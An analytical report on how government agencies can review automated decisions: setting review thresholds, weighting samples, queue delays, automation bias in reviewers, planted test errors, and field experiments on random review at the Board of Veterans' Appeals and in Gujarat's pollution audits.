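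A sample may contain no cases of a rare, serious error, such as a licence for a company that the agency has banned, even when such errors do occur. If n files show no such error, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements. After 1,000 clean files the limit is 0.3%, which would allow up to 300 such licences a year. Lowering the limit below 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean files.

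Those figures assume each file is an independent draw. Suppose the agency saves effort by taking 20 files from each of 50 nights, and a bad data feed spoils every decision on a few nights of the year. The 1,000 files would contain much less information than 1,000 independent draws, because files from the same night tend to be right or wrong together.

### When a file is worth reviewing

The example took the threshold as given. To derive one, let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, L the harm a correction would avoid, and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. A perfect reviewer removes that loss at a cost of c, so the agency should review when p × L > c, or p > c/L.

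If a wrong refusal costs an importer $1,500, a $60 review is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 4%. If a wrongly issued licence does $6,000 of harm, the cut-off is 1%. An agency that used 4% for both would skip many licences worth reviewing. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* uses a similar product, R = I(1 − C), where I is the possible impact on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is confidence. R corresponds to p × L only if 1 − C is the true probability of error.

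The rule changes when reviewers make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* shows that if a share r of files is still wrong after review, review is worthwhile only when p > r + c/L. That version gives every error the same cost. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) prices reviewers' mistakes by type, which matters here because overturning a correct refusal creates a wrongly issued licence, causing $6,000 of harm. If staff catch 70% of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of correct refusals, the cut-off for refusals rises from 4% to about 11%. Reviewing a group of refusals with a 6% error rate would then, on average, cost more than it saves.

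According to Yu and colleagues, review improves accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the software on the files they receive. In the threshold group, reviewers would have to be right more than 94% of the time, because the software is right on 94% of these files even though they are its worst. In their simulation, software predicted whether the Columbia River would be dangerously warm for salmon and was right on 92.7% of days. Review by simulated people who were right 90% of the time lowered accuracy to 91.3%, while review by those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

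This assumes the agency has enough staff to review every file above the cut-off. If it doesn't, it should rank files by expected saving, which is p × L − c for a perfect reviewer, and work down the list until its capacity runs out. Each additional reviewer then saves less than the one before. If the agency wants only to maximise the number of correct decisions under a fixed budget, it should instead review the files where the software's probability is closest to 50%, according to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026). When harm is counted too, a file with a probability far from 50% can be at the top of the list, such as a licence that is 97% likely to be correct but would be disastrous if it were not.

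### How a threshold fails

The rule depends on the true probability of error, but the agency has only a score. If the score is uninformative, the 1,000 highest-scoring decisions contain about 20 errors, the same as a random sample of that size, but unlike a random sample they don't give the agency an estimate of the overall error rate. If the score underestimates the risk of error in one kind of case, those cases stay below the cutoff year after year.

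A score that ranks errors better can still lead to worse decisions. In the river study, Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of warning sign into an estimate of the chance that the software was wrong. This estimate ranked errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did, but using it cost more, at 0.567 a day against 0.416, where 1 is the cost of a review. A missed warm day cost as much as 100 reviews in their scenario, so a prediction counted as safe only if its estimated chance of error was below 1%, and they had too little data to estimate chances that small. The combined estimate sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the software's confidence.

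The same study also covered ten other river stations, where conditions were different. The software was wrong there on between 34% and 83% of days, yet the confidence rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. A separate check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, so every day went to review. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only with perfect reviewers and no limit on their number. A new trade agreement or a redesigned application form could affect an agency's software in a similar way, and a check of this kind would at least show that the confidence score no longer applied.

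Firms can also learn where the cut-off is. Suppose declared value counts heavily in the food agency's score, and importers responsible for 30 of the 60 errors in the threshold group split their consignments to stay just below the cut-off. Reviewers now find 30 errors instead of 60, and the error rate in the group falls from 6% to about 3%. This looks like better compliance to the director. Only a review of files below the cut-off would show that the errors had moved there. The agency could keep the cut-off secret or vary it, but staff, consultants and repeat applicants may still work it out.

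### Weighting a mixed sample

An agency that reviews mostly high-risk files cannot estimate its overall error rate by pooling the results. In the split design, staff find about 22 errors in the 500 files from the random and threshold groups. That is 4.4%, more than double the true rate.

Weighting corrects for this by counting each reviewed file in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Suppose the agency randomly selects 300 of the 1,000 high-scoring files and 200 of the other 99,000 for review. Each reviewed high-scoring file had a 30% chance of selection, so it stands for 3.33 files, while each of the other reviewed files stands for 495. The 18 errors found in the high-scoring group then represent 60, and the roughly four found among the rest represent about 1,940. The total is about 2,000, or 2% of all decisions. This method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, calculates the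 error rate as (1/N) × Σ(y/π), where N is the number of decisions, y is 1 for a reviewed decision that was wrong and 0 otherwise, and π is that decision's probability of selection.

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. One more error among the 200 ordinary files would add 495 errors to the estimated total, or half a percentage point, so the margin of error stays at about 1.9 points. Appeals add little to the estimate because firms choose whether to appeal, and nobody knows how likely a given firm is to do so. The agency can treat appealed decisions as a separate group and count their errors directly, but it still needs a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

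Henderson and colleagues worked with the IRS to test a more flexible design on tax returns. They used returns from 2006 to 2014 that human examiners had already audited, treating these as the whole population. Each year a program chose 600 returns out of more than 10,000. In the design they propose, adaptive bin sampling, a model predicts how much tax an audit would recover and sorts returns into bins by that prediction. The program picks bins with probabilities that rise with the predicted amount, then draws returns at random within each bin. Every return keeps some chance of selection, so the results can be weighted.

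| Way of choosing returns | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest amounts, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

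Adaptive bin sampling was right on average, but its results varied 1.7 times as much as those of a purely random sample. In a single year, the biased estimate in the table's third row would usually have been closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. Their caution is reasonable because an agency can calculate the spread from its own sample, but can measure the bias only by auditing more returns at random.

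The IRS now combines the two aims more simply. For tax year 2021, according to GAO, it selected 1,500 returns for research audits at random across all subgroups of returns and another 2,500 for their likely tax change.

### Queues and deadlines

So far the example has counted files by the year and ignored when they arrive. In the simplest queue model, files arrive at random, most reviews are short and a few are long, and the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals). An office that can review 100 files a day and receives 90 takes 0.1 day on average. If arrivals rise by a tenth, to 99, the average file takes a full day, ten times as long, because the office has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. At 100 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit.

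Smaller offices have longer delays at the same load. The food agency can review 1,000 files a year, or four per working day. With 900 files a year, the average time is 2.5 working days, but with 990 it is 25, or five weeks. In this model, about 45% of files would then miss a 28-day deadline like the one in Australian food law, even though the office would have enough staff to review all 990. These are long-run averages, and a queue so close to capacity may take years to reach them.

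Files wait longer when review times vary more. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before a review begins: ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × s, where ρ is the share of capacity in use, s is the average time per review, and v measures how much review times vary. The simplest model has v = 1. If a few difficult appeals take days and v rises to 4, the wait is two and a half times as long for the same number of files and average review time.

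Overloaded reviewers may check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it is rational for an overloaded team to examine only riskier cases and to spend less time on each. The errors it misses can come back as complaints and corrections, which add to the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where people make the decisions. After promotions cut the hours examiners were allowed per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. If the food agency halves the time per file, it can read twice as many files, but it will find more errors only if its staff still catch more than half as many per file.

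The cost c in the threshold rule therefore varies with the queue instead of staying at $60, because each file that joins a long queue also delays the files behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call the cost of this delay the shadow price of capacity. They conclude that the cut-off should rise as the backlog grows and fall when the software becomes less reliable. The backlog can grow just as the software becomes less reliable, since a faulty update may also bring in a wave of appeals. If arrivals and unreliability are high enough in combination, no cut-off in their model can keep errors acceptably low without the queue growing without limit, so the agency has to hire staff or automate less.

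*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. The designer must then add reviewers, send them fewer cases or block that kind of action. If no reviewer is free in time, the system must refuse the action. This is a sound default for a payment that nobody could recover. For licences, it protects the public from wrong approvals, but applicants like Marlow would wait for a review and then be refused because no reviewer was free.

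### Audits now, less review later

Random audits seem expensive at $3,000 per correction, but their results can later justify leaving more decisions to the software. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* describes a framework that uses a fraud score to send each transaction to automatic approval, human review or automatic blocking. People review the transactions in a given range of scores until random audits have shown, with a set level of confidence, that few enough of them are fraudulent. The software may then approve transactions in that range.

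On one day in its tests on online payments, the framework had results from 6,643 earlier audits, including 85 errors. From these it calculated that the error rate was at most 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions. Staff would have reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, a total of 798 reviews, or about 24% of the day's transactions. The approved group contained 41 frauds, a rate of 1.48%.

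When results took three days to arrive, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% cut the share of all online payments that humans reviewed from 27.0% to 23.2%. The share then rose to 29.5% at a 20% audit rate and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, evidence built up slowly, so more payments stayed with the reviewers. Above 10%, the extra audits took more time than they saved. In tests on card payments and cryptocurrency transfers, with no delay in results, the best audit rate was 20%.

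Audit evidence also becomes less reliable over time. The framework therefore adds an allowance for how much the error rate may have risen since the audits, and this can use up most of the risk limit. When the allowance grew by 1% of the risk limit per day, the share of online payments that the software could handle alone fell from 84.4% to 53.0%; at 2.5% per day, it fell to 5.4%. The size of the allowance is a judgement, because past audits cannot rule out a more recent change. A licensing agency might learn quickly whether a decision was correct if a reviewer only has to check a company register, but it might take years if an error only comes to light through an unsafe shipment.

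The tests used public transaction data with simulated audits, and the workload figures count reviews without modelling queues or shifts. For card payments, people reviewed 46% of transactions on average, but in at least one period in twenty they had to review all of them. An agency that staffed for the average would have had a backlog in those periods.

### What the arithmetic leaves to judgement

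The example assumes values for several inputs that would have to be measured in practice, such as the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of wronged firms that appeal. It also holds the number of errors fixed. The figure of $3,000 per correction therefore overstates the cost of random audits if the prospect of one prevents errors by making firms more careful with their applications, and understates it if the only effect is more paperwork for honest firms.

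How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgement. The table puts appeals far ahead because it counts a wrong refusal and a wrong licence equally. If a wrong licence matters w times as much as a wrong refusal, appeals correct 300 units of harm, the threshold group 30 + 30w and the random sample 10 + 10w. The threshold group then corrects more harm than appeals when w exceeds 9, and the random sample does when w exceeds 29. A director could defend a weight of 50 for spices that may carry salmonella, but might choose 1 for a licence that mainly serves to collect a fee. If nobody in authority chooses the weight, the staff member who sets the cut-off or divides up the review hours will in effect choose it, probably without recording a reason.

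## Laboratory experiments: do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

In the worked calculation, staff caught 70% of the errors they were shown. Experiments have produced catch rates well above and well below that. In most of them, a person decides after seeing the software's recommendation, rather than overturning an automated decision that has already gone out. The mental task is much the same, though, because the person has to notice that an output doesn't fit the evidence.

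In an early test, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), online workers read profiles of US defendants awaiting trial and estimated the risk that each would miss court or be arrested again. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk score made worse predictions than the algorithm did alone, and they could not tell how accurate either they or the algorithm had been. The scores also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Gaube and colleagues cite the study as evidence that oversight can itself add bias. But the workers were not judges, and they were predicting future events, which nothing in the file could confirm or rule out.

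### Trained staff and wrong suggestions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the benefit's rules without looking anything up. The 31 who worked unaided got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had set the suggestions in advance so that between none and 21 of the 45 were wrong.

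Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher than the unaided group, but wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions where at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time unaided, 73% with a correct suggestion, and about 20% with a wrong one. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds on questions that most people could answer unaided, although only four of the 35 were that easy.

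The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time. On hard questions, their own accuracy was only 65% even when every suggestion was correct. Telling them to be more sceptical would therefore have prevented some mistakes and caused others.

Reviewers did much better in an experiment where they could check the recommendation against a file. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students real debt-collection files from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A court issues a default judgment when the defendant has not responded, so the court is often the only party looking for faults in the claim. The students decided whether each file met seven legal requirements. One group worked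 unaided, and the other saw a language model's recommendation on each requirement, with the supporting passages highlighted in the original documents.

The aided students' accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, and they took about a quarter less time per requirement. They caught most of the software's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students judged correctly.

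| Defect in the file | Reviews of files with the defect | Defect caught (unaided; aided) | File without the defect accepted (unaided; aided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73%; 82% | 82%; 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61%; 94% | 93%; 91% |
| Needs an amended claim | 44 | 86%; 89% | 69%; 82% |

The first row rests on so few files that the aided group's lead in catching defects is a single review. The last column rests on more data and is more worrying for anyone planning random audits. Unaided students wrongly rejected 18% of the files that had no defect serious enough to prevent judgment, while the rate of overturning correct decisions assumed in the worked example was only 1%. At 18%, a random sample of 1,000 licence decisions would produce about 176 false reversals and at most 20 real ones. Experienced staff would presumably do better than students new to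 the task, but an agency would be wise to have someone check a proposed override before it takes effect.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the caseworkers had to know the rule, whereas the law students could turn to the highlighted page. Marlow's refusal was the kind of error the law students faced, since anyone with both registration numbers could see it. A forecast that an importer will bring in unsafe food is closer to the questions that Green and Chen's volunteers faced.

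### Reliance that builds up

A licensing officer may see the same software's output for years, but many experiments last an afternoon. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the psychologist Nicolas Spatola describes his own experiments on how reliance develops. People whose system gave them direct answers came to rely on it more over time than people whose system supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or error rates, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

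A four-week study at the MIT Media Lab supports the same conclusion. *Your brain on AI* (Conner-Simons) reports that a chatbot at first made participants 21% more accurate at telling real news from fake. By the fourth week they were 15% worse without it than they had been at the start, though about a quarter of them felt they had improved. They had lost skill at the task itself, which a reviewer needs to see that an output is wrong.

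It is less clear whether better software makes reviewers careless. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability from their résumés. Recruiters with better software spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with poorer software. Gosciak and colleagues found the opposite overall, with caseworkers scoring higher when their chatbot was more accurate. The caseworkers may not have relaxed with a better chatbot because they couldn't tell how good it was. They also knew less about the questions to begin with, so they gained more by following it.

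### Rare errors are easier to miss

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers in the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers who seldom find a target give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. They also raise fewer false alarms. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

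If the effect holds for files, reviewers will miss the largest share of errors in random samples, where errors are rare. In the food agency's case, 30% of appealed decisions were wrong but only 2% of randomly drawn ones. Suppose staff catch 90% of the errors in appeals and 60% of those in the random sample. They would then find errors in 1.2% of the sample. If the agency corrected that figure using the catch rate from appeals, it would divide by 0.9 and report 1.3%, still well below 2%. To correct it properly, the agency needs a catch rate measured in the random sample.

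Improvements in the software would distort the figures further. If a new version halved the true error rate to 1%, and reviewers caught only 50% of errors because errors had become rarer, the measured rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.5%. That is a drop of more than half, so the director would see a larger proportional improvement than the real one.

Extending these results from images to files is an inference. Someone scanning an X-ray decides when to stop looking, whereas an officer with a checklist has a fixed number of comparisons to make, each with a definite answer. A checklist may therefore weaken the effect, although an officer who has ticked the same box 400 times may stop reading what it refers to. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* reaches a similar conclusion by considering incentives, arguing that keeping people vigilant costs more as the software's errors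 become rarer.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list some obvious remedies that have failed. Making searchers wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Video recording improved detection in general, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Experiments with two searchers have given mixed results.

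### Planted errors

Many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners on the job. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Managers can compare each screener's monthly detection rate with a standard, and screeners who fall below it go back for training.

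Planted targets were designed for training and measurement, but they may also help people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among lopsided Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, scattered through the session or in one batch, the students found more Ts in the ordinary trials. They also searched slightly longer before deciding that no T was there, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

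In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. Practice at finding one letter did little to help people find the other. The benefit seems to come from making the target feel more common, and feedback was not the main cause.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe's team added bursts of frequent targets, searchers found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screeners did not detect more cancers when test images were inserted than when two people screened each image.

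Planted errors would let an agency measure the catch rate it needs, even if they didn't help reviewers detect more errors. The food agency could take settled files whose correct outcome it knows, attach the wrong decision to each, and put them in the review queue under test numbers. Staff would know that some files are tests but not which ones. The system would have to remove each test file before a notice went out or anyone counted it as an override.

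Suppose 100 of the year's 1,000 reviews are test files, at a cost of $6,000, and staff catch 70 of the planted errors. The catch rate is then 70%, give or take 9 percentage points. If staff find errors in 1.4% of the genuine files, the true rate is probably between about 1.8% and 2.3%, before allowing for sampling error in those files. The agency should also include settled files with the correct decision attached, to learn how often staff overturn correct decisions.

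Planting errors can change the catch rate it is meant to measure. With 100 planted errors, about 12% of the files in the queue are wrong instead of 2%, so staff may become more alert to real errors as well as planted ones. The extra alertness is welcome, but the agency cannot use the new catch rate to correct last year's figures, or next year's if it stops planting errors.

Choosing which errors to plant is harder, because an agency can copy only the kinds of mistake it already knows about. After Marlow's case, the food agency might plant dozens of mistaken name matches, and its staff would become good at comparing registration numbers. If Becker and colleagues' finding carries over, the staff would be little better at noticing that a fee had been paid the previous week. People outside the team should therefore create some of the planted files, with instructions to invent errors that nobody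 has reported.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the software's output cannot copy it, but they may then cling to their own view. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, but this preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Judging first could therefore reduce blind agreement but also lead reviewers to reject good advice. A small study described in Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?* found that people thought more critically when they worked through part of a problem themselves before turning to a chatbot, but their task was writing an essay, which is quite different from finding an error in a file. Judging first also means doing the whole review by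 hand, so it suits a sample or a high-stakes refusal better than a long queue.

Many systems let a reviewer confirm a decision with one click but require a written explanation for an override. An experiment with 2,784 people suggests that this is a mistake. Participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI, and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which presents the experiment, also found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their success better than age or other demographic characteristics. Requiring a reason for either decision would make the effort more equal, but the experiment didn't test whether explaining agreement helps, and reviewers might simply paste in a standard sentence.

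**Time limits.** Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend only about four minutes on each default judgment. Of 92 requests that Worledge and colleagues sampled, the court rejected none on the grounds they studied, although six had defects that should have stopped the judgment. The students had up to ten minutes and caught most such defects even without software, but they also had an explicit checklist, so their results can't be attributed to time alone. More time alone may do little, since forced delays did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment, any requirement that a student had not reached when time ran out counted as satisfied, so a defect could pass unread.

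Telling reviewers why a case was flagged seems to help them catch errors if the explanation points to the doubtful part of the output. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* found that colour-coded highlighting helped people spot wrong information from a language model without affecting other outcomes, such as how long they took. In an Accenture experiment described by Fortune (2024), heavy highlighting helped people detect errors and omissions but slowed them down, and marking only possible errors and omissions gave a better balance of accuracy and speed. Longer explanations are less reliable. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, so their tool shows passages that a reader can check.

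Highlighting shows reviewers where to look, whereas reviewers who are told that a file was "selected at random" can infer that it is probably fine. If people are less careful when errors are rare, an agency should mix random files with high-scoring ones and hide which is which until the reviewer has decided. The agency would lose the benefit of explaining high scores at the start, but it could show reviewers the reasons afterwards and let them look again.

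### From paid volunteers to a senior official

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the few studies that found bias among such experts found much less of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point.

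Professional experience may not protect officials from these errors. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Gosciak's caseworkers were professionals answering questions about a benefit they deal with, and wrong suggestions still misled them. However, they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, and they were not the government staff who decide claims. The Los Angeles court's record was also worse than that of students with 80 minutes of training. Expertise probably helps most when officials have time to use it.

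A senior official has more at stake than any of these participants, because her name is on the decision. Whether that makes her more careful may depend on what she is held accountable for. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* describes six experiments with more than 1,300 people, which found that employees let AI errors through mainly because they weren't held accountable for checking. SERVSIG, a network of services researchers, adds that holding people accountable for outcomes reduces the risk of errors, while holding them accountable for following a procedure can create a false sense of thoroughness. An official whose signature certifies only that a review took place is accountable just for following the procedure.

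The director of licensing also seldom sees the software's raw output, because a clerk has usually read the file first and added a recommendation. In *Exploring the superiority of human expertise over algorithmic expertise* (2023), Spatola reports that human expertise influenced decision-makers more than an algorithm's did. The director may find it harder to reject a wrong answer that the clerk has endorsed than one that comes straight from the software. An agency could test for this by planting an error in a file before the clerk reads it and, if the clerk misses it, letting the file go on to the director.

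## Field experiments: random review against chosen targets

Laboratory experiments test whether a reviewer notices an error. An agency also needs to know whether the review changes what happens afterwards, and it can seldom tell from its ordinary records. If the food agency reviewed its riskiest licences and they still led to more unsafe shipments than the rest, the review might have failed, or it might have prevented even more unsafe shipments. When the agency picks files at random, the reviewed and unreviewed groups start out alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the review.

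The experiments below concern judges, factories, clinics and taxpayers. Software made none of the decisions in them, and only the Senegal experiment used a risk score to select any of the cases.

### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes between US military veterans and the Department of Veterans Affairs, mostly over disability payments. A veteran who loses can appeal to a specialised court. The court may reverse the decision or send the case back to the Board to be reconsidered (a remand).

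*New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the Board set up a quality review programme in 1998. For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate.

In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) tested the programme on nearly 600,000 cases, most of them never reviewed. Between 2003 and 2016, a team of full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum, and the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. David Ames, a co-author of the study, had run the review office.

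The programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and the sample was large enough to make this estimate precise. A smaller agency could not be as confident in its results. If the food agency reviewed 1,000 random files and firms would normally appeal 1% of them, it would expect ten appeals. If it received only five, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The Board could report high accuracy because its reviewers used a lenient standard. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, written by two of the study's researchers, reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back about three-quarters. The second figure covers only contested decisions, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The first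 is stronger because it compares how the reviewers and the court judged the same decisions.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate on which the Board was judged, so stricter reviewers would have made the Board look worse. In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. The lenient standard also limited how much the reviews could improve decisions. At a reported accuracy of 94%, the attorneys objected to about six drafts in every 100, so the other 94 went out as written even if the judges fixed all six.

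GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describes the programme as still running, with attorneys who look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". A majority of the team and its chief must agree that a draft contains such an error before anyone writes to the judge. In the 2022 financial year, the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under the newer of the Board's two appeal procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Meanwhile, the court was sending back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the cases that reached it.

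About three-quarters of the reasons for those remands concerned the Board's explanation of its findings, which the court considered inadequate. Whether an explanation is adequate is usually debatable, so a search for undebatable errors will tend to miss the court's most common complaint. Board officials replied that the court has broad licence to remand because the law does not define an adequate explanation, and that many remands come from mediation without a judge examining the case. They have a point, because a remand does not establish that the veteran should have won. But court officials told GAO that when the department's lawyers agree to a remand, they are generally acknowledging a factual or legal error or a need for more information.

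This standard creates a different problem from the reviewer inattention seen in the laboratory. Planted errors would not have exposed it, because attorneys could catch every undebatable error that managers planted and still pass the decisions the court would later reject. An agency can detect it only by comparing its reviewers' verdicts with those of an independent body on the same files.

The reviewers who received the randomly drawn drafts also had no power to override them. The judge who had signed the draft received the memorandum and was free to ignore it, and in 2023 the Board did not track whether judges made the corrections. It has since begun to do so, and under a procedure adopted in December 2024, judges have ten days to state whether they will correct a flagged error. By July 2025 officials were reporting high compliance, according to GAO's follow-up. Because that rate is based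 on what judges say they have done or will do, a fall in remands would be better evidence that veterans are receiving sounder decisions.

The experiment could not detect whether the chance of a review made judges more careful with every draft, because that would have improved reviewed and unreviewed cases alike. The study is therefore good evidence that review did not help the files the attorneys read, but much weaker evidence of how the judges would have worked without the programme.

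### Extra factory inspections in Gujarat

The pollution control board in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, supervises about 20,000 plants, and its staff decide which ones to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to double the inspection rate for a treatment group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. The control group received only the visits the board would have made anyway.

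Duflo and colleagues found that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation, but complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often. The researchers also found that the extra inspections did not make the board more likely to identify extreme polluters, the plants that mattered most to enforcement.

To explain this, Duflo and colleagues modeled how the board and the plants respond to each other. In the paper's 2014 working version, they estimated the model from 10,000 interactions between the board and the plants. The costs of regulation fell largely on extremely polluting plants, and random visits seldom reached one. The average inspection in the treatment group therefore cost a plant about half as much, in penalties and the work of complying, as the average inspection in the control group. A manager whose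 plant is slightly over the limit has little reason to buy new equipment after a visit that leads to a warning.

The board targeted its own inspections at the plants it expected to be the dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half the plants received less than one. When Duflo and colleagues used the model to simulate other policies, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not measure this ratio, so its accuracy depends on how well the model describes the plants' behaviour. The weak effect of the random visits in the experiment is consistent with the simulated result.

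The board's discretion did better than chance even though, according to the same study, its information about pollution was poor. The study also found that better monitoring would reduce emissions, and discretion might have done better still with good measurements. But it left half the plants with so few visits that one of them could have become much dirtier before anyone noticed. A few random inspections among those plants would be a simple way to check that the board was still targeting the right ones.

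### Auditors whom the factory hires and pays

Gujarat's more polluting plants must also submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the plant no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

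The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. About half, chosen at random, entered the new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants in the control group reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees. An honest audit would have cost more than that at most plants. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

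Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in the new system. These back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would repeat. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

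Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract less attention than an implausibly clean result. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points (80%) less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system. Better auditors cannot explain that difference within the same firms, so the change in incentives probably does.

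The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report because the board reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

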